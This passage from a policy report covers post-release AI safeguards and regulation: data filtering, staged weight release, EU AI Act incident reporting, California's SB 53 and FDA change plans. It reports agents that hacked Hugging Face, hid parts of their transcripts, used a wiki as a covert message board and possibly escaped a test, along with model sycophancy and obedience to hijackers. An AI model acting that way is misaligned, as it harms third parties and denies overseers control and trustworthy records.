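Their filter saves computation the same way a two-stage monitor does. A simple word search picks out documents containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main training text. A small classifier can then select which of those documents to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed everything the word search found, including many harmless texts.

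The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics, and O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on about 300 million tokens of the missing material. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models whose safeguards were added after the main training.

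These results are promising, but they come from small models and from tests of factual knowledge, which is only part of what building a weapon requires. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, so a search tool might supply much of what the filter removed. Casper and colleagues add that even thousands of steps of further training can be cheap and may not be a serious obstacle.

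According to Casper and colleagues, filtering seems to work for knowledge of a whole scientific field but not for simpler tendencies such as toxicity. It would therefore probably not have prevented R1's tendency to obey hijackers. Filtering is also difficult for cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

Two papers from October 2026 disagree about how durable filtering is. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that removing viral proteins from the training data made protein models worse at predicting those proteins but not others, and that the effect was stronger in larger models. It describes filtering as the most durable safeguard so far, but the general problem as unsolved. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that the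 durability in *Deep Ignorance* was an artefact of how the researchers represented the model, and that filtering may add little or no durability. Until researchers settle this, a developer should not rely on filtering alone when releasing a dangerous model.

### Releasing in stages

Developers can also delay publishing the weights while they still control access. Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights because the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned. Selected security partners tested it before the weights came out on 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

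Z.AI reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, slightly above Claude Fable 5's 83.8. It was worse than Fable 5 at exploiting them. 凤凰网's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that the licence requires a safety review only from organisations that have annual revenue above $10 billion and want to offer the model as a service. This rule gives Z.AI some influence over the largest hosts, but it will not stop criminals. The delay was more useful because it gave Z.AI a last chance to find problems while it could still withhold the model.

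### The case for open weights and the case against

Much of the research on probes and steering vectors depends on open weights, because outsiders cannot inspect the activations of a closed model. Open weights also let hospitals and banks keep sensitive data on their own machines. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes other uses that large companies have little reason to support. For example, a New Zealand broadcaster builds speech models for te reo Māori under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them.

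Running its own copy of R1 also gives a company control over changes to the model. The company cannot lose access overnight, as Fable 5's users did in June 2026, and nobody can secretly make the model's answers worse. People who use a hosted copy do not have this protection. Most of the unannounced API changes that Chauvin and colleagues suspected were in open-weight models.

The main argument against releasing weights is that release cannot be undone and reaches everyone at once. A developer that keeps its weights private can limit a dangerous ability to vetted researchers, but anyone can download published weights. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

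Whether to publish the weights depends on the model. If people can already get the same help elsewhere, publishing them adds little danger and brings real benefits. If a model is the first to offer a dangerous ability, a mistake could be permanent, so the developer should have much stronger evidence that it is safe before releasing it. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in summer 2026 and decided against it.

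### How far behind open models are

The delay between a closed model gaining an ability and an open one matching it gives society a chance to prepare. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures this delay by finding the first day a publicly available closed model reached the open model's score on a general index. Other researchers use different tests.

| Open-weight model | Date | Distance behind closed models | Source |
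|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days at release | Raschka |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | 6–7 months on cybersecurity | Barry |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days at release | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 days at release | Raschka |

The choice of tests makes a large difference. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind, but CAISI (2026) included non-public tests and found an eight-month gap. The cybersecurity figure for GLM-5.3 comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. The analysis suggests that the model's excellent CyberGym score overstates its general hacking skill.

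On 3 December 2026, the strongest open-weight model on Raschka's index was Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model. It scored 337 points, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368. The strongest American open-weight model, Ergo, scored 323, about the level that Fable 5 reached in June. Anthropic put extensive filters around Fable 5, and six months later anyone could download a model of similar general ability and run it without filters. A similar overall score does not mean that Ergo is equally good at biology or cyberattacks. Companies may also get somewhat more warning than these figures suggest because, as Raschka notes, they may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

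## Legal duties after release: the EU AI Act and US medical-device rules

Developers made most of the corrections described so far because they chose to, or because users and journalists complained. When the US government forced Fable 5 off the market in June 2026, it used export controls, which were not designed for faulty AI products. The European Union's AI Act requires some developers to monitor their products after release, report serious incidents and reassess the risks when something changes. US medical-device law lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a maker's updates in advance.

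The AI Act applies to companies that put AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the amended law). The Act calls a company that develops a product and puts it on the market a provider, and an organisation that uses the product a deployer. Most duties after release fall on providers of high-risk systems and the largest general-purpose models.

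### High-risk systems

A system is high-risk if its use could seriously affect people's safety or rights. Examples are software that ranks job applicants and AI used as a safety component in a medical device. A general chatbot is not normally high-risk, but a recruitment tool built on the same model is.

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must monitor it for as long as it is in use. *Article 72*, as published by the European Commission, requires a documented monitoring system that "actively and systematically" collects and analyses performance data, some of which may come from deployers. The provider must use the data to check that the AI system still meets the requirements that applied at launch, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. It must also write a monitoring plan and, where relevant, analyse how the AI system interacts with others.

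Article 72 does not list what to measure, and participants in the NIST workshops on monitoring often complained of the same gap. The EU originally planned a compulsory template for companies' monitoring plans. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. Companies can now fit their plans to the way they work, but regulators will find the plans harder to compare.

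Providers must also report serious incidents to the authorities. These are incidents that "directly or indirectly" lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes broad industry criticism that many of these terms are vague. The Act required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025, but the European Commission (2025) published only a draft that September, which does not cover general-purpose models.

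After reporting, the provider has to investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider must tell the authorities before investigating in a way that alters the system and might hide the cause. A company that wants to find a faulty instruction by deleting lines of a prompt, as xAI did with Grok, could avoid altering the system by experimenting on a copy.

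### The largest general-purpose models

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from a model's most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. *Article 55* requires providers to evaluate these models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the models against theft and attack, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

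The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, turns those broad duties into detailed commitments. Signing is voluntary. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign must still comply with Article 55 and show in some other way that it does. Following the Code helps a company show compliance but does not prove it.

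Signatories to the Code promise to monitor their models after release, for example by collecting user feedback, running bug bounties, searching public forums, analysing logs in ways that preserve privacy, and reviewing model reasoning that outsiders cannot see. A company that builds products on its own model must also monitor the model in those products.

The company must also give some independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable released version, to that version's reasoning, and to a version with as few safeguards as possible. It may not retaliate against evaluators for publishing their findings or train on their tests without permission. The limit on training should reassure evaluators who worry about showing private test questions to a developer, as some did with Fable 5. The company doesn't have to provide this access if it shows that the model is about as safe as one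 it has already assessed.

Before releasing a model, the signatory sends a report on the model's risks to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report includes the system prompt, the reasons for considering the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold.

A signatory must update the report when something materially undermines the report's reasoning, such as further training, a new tool, more computing power for each answer, a change in how people use the model, or a serious incident. If the signatory is deliberately making the change, it must finish a full new risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. It must also send an update at least every six months for each of its most capable models, unless the model has not changed or a more capable one is due within a month.

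### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The Code's deadlines are similar to those for high-risk systems, with an extra one for cybersecurity.

| Incident | High-risk systems | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
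| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days (2 if the breach is widespread) | 15 days |

The first report under the Code covers what happened, who suffered harm, which model was involved and what the company is doing about it. A full analysis of the cause can come later. The company then reports at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days after that.

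The time limit under the Code starts when the company learns that its model was involved. OpenAI learned on 20 July 2026 that its agents were involved in the Hugging Face intrusion, so a five-day limit would have expired on 25 July, two weeks after the attack began. A company with poor monitoring therefore gets more time. To prevent this, the Code requires signatories to look for incidents in press reports, social media and research papers.

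OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) argues that the breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. One reason for doubt is that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. The agent that did most of the damage at Hugging Face ran on a model OpenAI had not released. MLex (2026) reports that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that lawyers and lawmakers are unsure whether it applies when a model escapes from a supposedly closed test.

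It is also unclear how serious an incident has to be to require a report. OpenAI filed one about the German coding wiki that its agents had used as a message board. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that nobody had shown measurable harm, so none of the Code's deadlines clearly applied. OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

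An incident like the wiki edits can be a useful warning even when it does little damage. Regulators could ask for a short notice whenever an agent gets out of its test environment, and a full report only when the consequences are serious.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

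SB 53 defines these incidents narrowly. They include:

- tampering with or theft of a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

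The Hugging Face breach probably did not meet the first three conditions, since nobody was hurt and no reported damage came close to $1 billion. Whether it met the fourth is more debatable. Some agents disguised parts of their transcripts. The law excludes evaluations designed to provoke deception, but this one was designed to test hacking. OpenAI could still have argued that the disguises did not show a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, say the breach shows the need for better information-sharing requirements.

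SB 53 is stronger than the EU rules in that it clearly covers models the public cannot use. It requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, normally every three months. Its penalties are much lower than the EU's, at up to $1 million per violation.

### Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Office can demand information, get access to a model for testing, and require a company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

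Under the Act, the Commission may "request" a withdrawal or recall, but a company that ignores the request can be fined, so in practice it is close to an order. Before using these powers, the office prefers to discuss problems with the company in what it calls technical compliance dialogues. This is slower than what happened to Fable 5 in June, but it gives the company a much better chance to answer the evidence.

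The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, as Cornelißen reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). By mid-October, the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

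A recall would work well for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, but it could not reach copies of an open-weight model like DeepSeek-R1 that people had already downloaded.

### What is in force in December 2026

The Digital Omnibus postponed most of the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. *Article 113* of the Act gives the new dates, and Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) describes the extra time for older general-purpose models.

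| Rules | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Largest general-purpose models | In force since 2 August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| General-purpose models released before August 2025 | Generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply |
| Ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as recruitment | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
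| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

Articles 72 and 73 have formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the Omnibus did not postpone the chapter that contains them. But the rules that decide which systems are high-risk do not apply until the later dates, so the two articles seem to cover almost no systems yet.

The EU said it delayed the rules because the technical standards and the national enforcement authorities were behind schedule, so companies would have had to spend money on compliance without knowing exactly what it required. The delay means that a recruitment tool can go another 16 months without any duty in force under the Act to monitor it.

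A company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can generally keep selling the same type without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This spares companies from rebuilding products that work, but it also gives them a reason not to improve old ones.

The ban on sexual images is the newest rule about correcting a product after release. It covers systems made to produce such images, and general systems that lack reasonable safeguards and foreseeably and repeatedly produce them. The European Union says providers should correct misuse that they observe or that people report, including ways around the safeguards. Which safeguards are reasonable depends partly on how the company released the system, so the developer of an open-weight model may have to do less than a company like xAI, which runs Grok itself.

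### When an update makes a product legally new

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider has to complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the EU AI Act's requirements. The provider has to repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that either affects whether the system meets the requirements or alters its intended purpose.

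Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks job applicants. Using it to decide which employees to dismiss would be a substantial modification because it would change the tool's purpose, but fixing a spelling mistake in a menu would not. Retraining the tool on new applications could also be a substantial modification, unless the company planned the retraining and described it and its effects on performance in the original documents. The Act specifically exempts such planned changes to systems that continue to learn after release.

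General-purpose models have no equivalent approval that a change could cancel. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, further training by the same developer normally counts as part of the same model's life, so the developer updates its risk report instead of starting again. Another company that modifies the model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than about a third of the computation used to train the original. Perplexity's retraining of R1 on answers to some 40,000 prompts surely used far less.

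### Approving changes in advance: the FDA's plans

The exemption for planned changes resembles one already used in the United States. A company that sells a medical device there normally needs a new FDA submission before making any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For software that the company retrains often, this can mean long waits for modest improvements. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The company can then make the changes described in the plan without another submission, as long as it follows the plan.

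The FDA's guidance from December 2024 sets out three parts:

- A description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker intends to make and how each would affect the device.
- A modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the software, test it and deliver the update, with the results it must achieve before release.
- An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

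The last requirement would have been useful to OpenAI in April 2025, when changes to GPT-4o each looked beneficial but together made the model sycophantic.

A hypothetical program flags possible collapsed lungs on chest X-rays so that a radiologist reads those X-rays sooner. When the FDA clears it, the program finds 90% of collapsed lungs and correctly leaves 92% of the other X-rays unflagged. The plan allows the program to be retrained on new images and extended to X-ray machines from a second manufacturer, but not to diagnose pneumonia or read children's X-rays.

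The protocol requires a test on 500 X-rays with a collapsed lung and 1,000 without, none of them used in training. To allow for chance, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval must be above 87% for the share of collapsed lungs detected and above 89% for the share of other X-rays correctly identified as having none. The lower end is approximately p − 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured rate and n is the number of X-rays in that group.

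After retraining, the program finds 460 of the 500 collapsed lungs, or 92%, and the lower end of the confidence interval is 89.6%. It correctly rules out a collapsed lung in 930 of the 1,000 other cases, or 93%, with a lower end of 91.4%. Both results meet the limits, so the maker can release the update for the original machines.

On the new manufacturer's machines, the program finds 40 of 50 collapsed lungs, or 80%. The lower end of the confidence interval is about 69%, so the maker cannot extend the program to those machines yet. The maker would have to go back to the FDA to lower the required minimum.

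In the impact assessment, the maker might note that most of the new training images come from one hospital, which could make the program work less well for patients elsewhere. The maker would therefore measure the program's performance for each hospital and patient group separately, as well as its average performance.

### How the plans work in practice

By January 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices. Only a small minority had a change control plan, partly because the FDA had authorised most of the devices before the final guidance came out. Outsiders cannot easily tell how often makers have used their plans, because a change made under a plan does not produce a new submission.

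An approved plan does not guarantee good monitoring, because the tests take place before each update and a device can get worse between updates when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating different patients. The FDA also relies on reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, most of which manufacturers must send within 30 days. Babic and colleagues studied these reports for about 950 AI devices in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025) and concluded that the reporting system was not good enough to assess the devices' safety.

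Incident reports suit visible accidents better than gradual declines in performance. If an X-ray program's detection rate falls from 90% to 85%, it misses five more collapsed lungs in every hundred, but no single missed case shows that the program has changed. In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how best to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, which suggests that it had not yet settled on a method.

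### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah has tried another approach, in which human review loosens as the AI treats more patients. On 5 October 2026 the state began a pilot that lets an AI from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

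A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect. From then until the 500th patient, physicians review the decisions afterward. After that, they check a weekly sample.

These numbers are large enough to reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If the AI makes a serious mistake with 1 patient in 100, there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of the first 100 patients is affected, but less than a 1% chance that none of the first 500 is. If it makes the mistake with 1 in 1,000, there is about a 61% chance that none of the 500 is affected. That risk is probably acceptable for acne creams, where most mistakes do limited harm. A pilot for heart drugs would need many more patients at each stage.

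If Nolla changed the underlying model after the 500th patient, its good record would be weaker evidence about the new version, because the earlier version treated those patients. The safest rule would be to return to full review after any major update.

### Could these rules govern a chatbot?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude may change every few weeks, which is too often for a regulator to approve each update separately. The FDA aims to review an ordinary device submission in about 90 days. At that speed, a developer that released an update every three weeks would have four more waiting by the time the first finished review. In the meantime, users would have to keep using a version with known faults.

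A predetermined plan would avoid the queue, but it depends on knowing what the product is for. The makers of the X-ray program can list its uses and test each one. No plan could list every use of a general chatbot, because people use it for programming, medical questions, short stories and thousands of other things. A plan's tests would also catch only the faults they were designed to find, so OpenAI's April 2025 update would have passed if the plan had used the company's own launch tests.

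Repeated testing also makes it more likely that a harmful update will pass by luck. If each harmful update has a 2.5% chance of passing, a developer that submitted 17 in a year would have about a 35% chance of getting at least one through. Reusing the same questions makes this worse, since developers gradually learn what passes. A regulator could reduce the problem by keeping some questions secret and replacing them regularly.

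Plans would work much better for some parts of a chatbot. A safety classifier has one job, so a developer can measure how many harmful requests it catches and how many harmless ones it blocks. Anthropic could have agreed limits for both figures before narrowing Fable 5's biology filter. It could then have changed the filter as often as it liked within those limits, and outsiders would have known that it still caught enough dangerous requests.

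The Code of Practice suits frequent updates better than device law does, because most updates need no new report. But the company decides for itself whether a change is material. OpenAI expected its April update to have a subtle effect, so it probably would not have reassessed the risks. The Code also mainly covers dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation, so it would do little about ordinary faults like Claude's serving bugs in 2025.

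Small changes can also add up. Suppose a company makes eight updates between two six-monthly reports, and each raises the rate of dangerous answers by 10%. Each update may seem immaterial on its own, but together they more than double the rate (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.1). The AI Office could prevent this by requiring companies to compare each update with the last version they fully assessed, not only with the previous update.

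Companies have objected to the Code for other reasons. Meta said in 2025 that it created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Google signed but warned that the rules could slow the development of AI in Europe. Some of this concern is reasonable, since a rule that delayed repairs could make products less safe. A developer should always be able to return immediately to a version it has already assessed and report the change afterward.

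Critics of the current rules worry that companies judge themselves and that too many incidents fall outside the reporting duties. Lawfare argues that how the AI Office uses its new powers in the first months will decide whether companies take the Code seriously or treat it as a voluntary gesture. The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that the office wants to be taken seriously, but it has also said that it prefers dialogue. It also has to judge companies that know far more about their models than it does.

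A company that builds a regulated product, such as a recruitment tool or medical device, on another developer's chatbot model may follow its own change plan perfectly and still have the developer change the model. It needs a contract that guarantees a fixed version and enough notice to test a replacement before the developer retires that version. The two weeks' notice that ChatGPT users got before GPT-4o was removed would rarely be enough.
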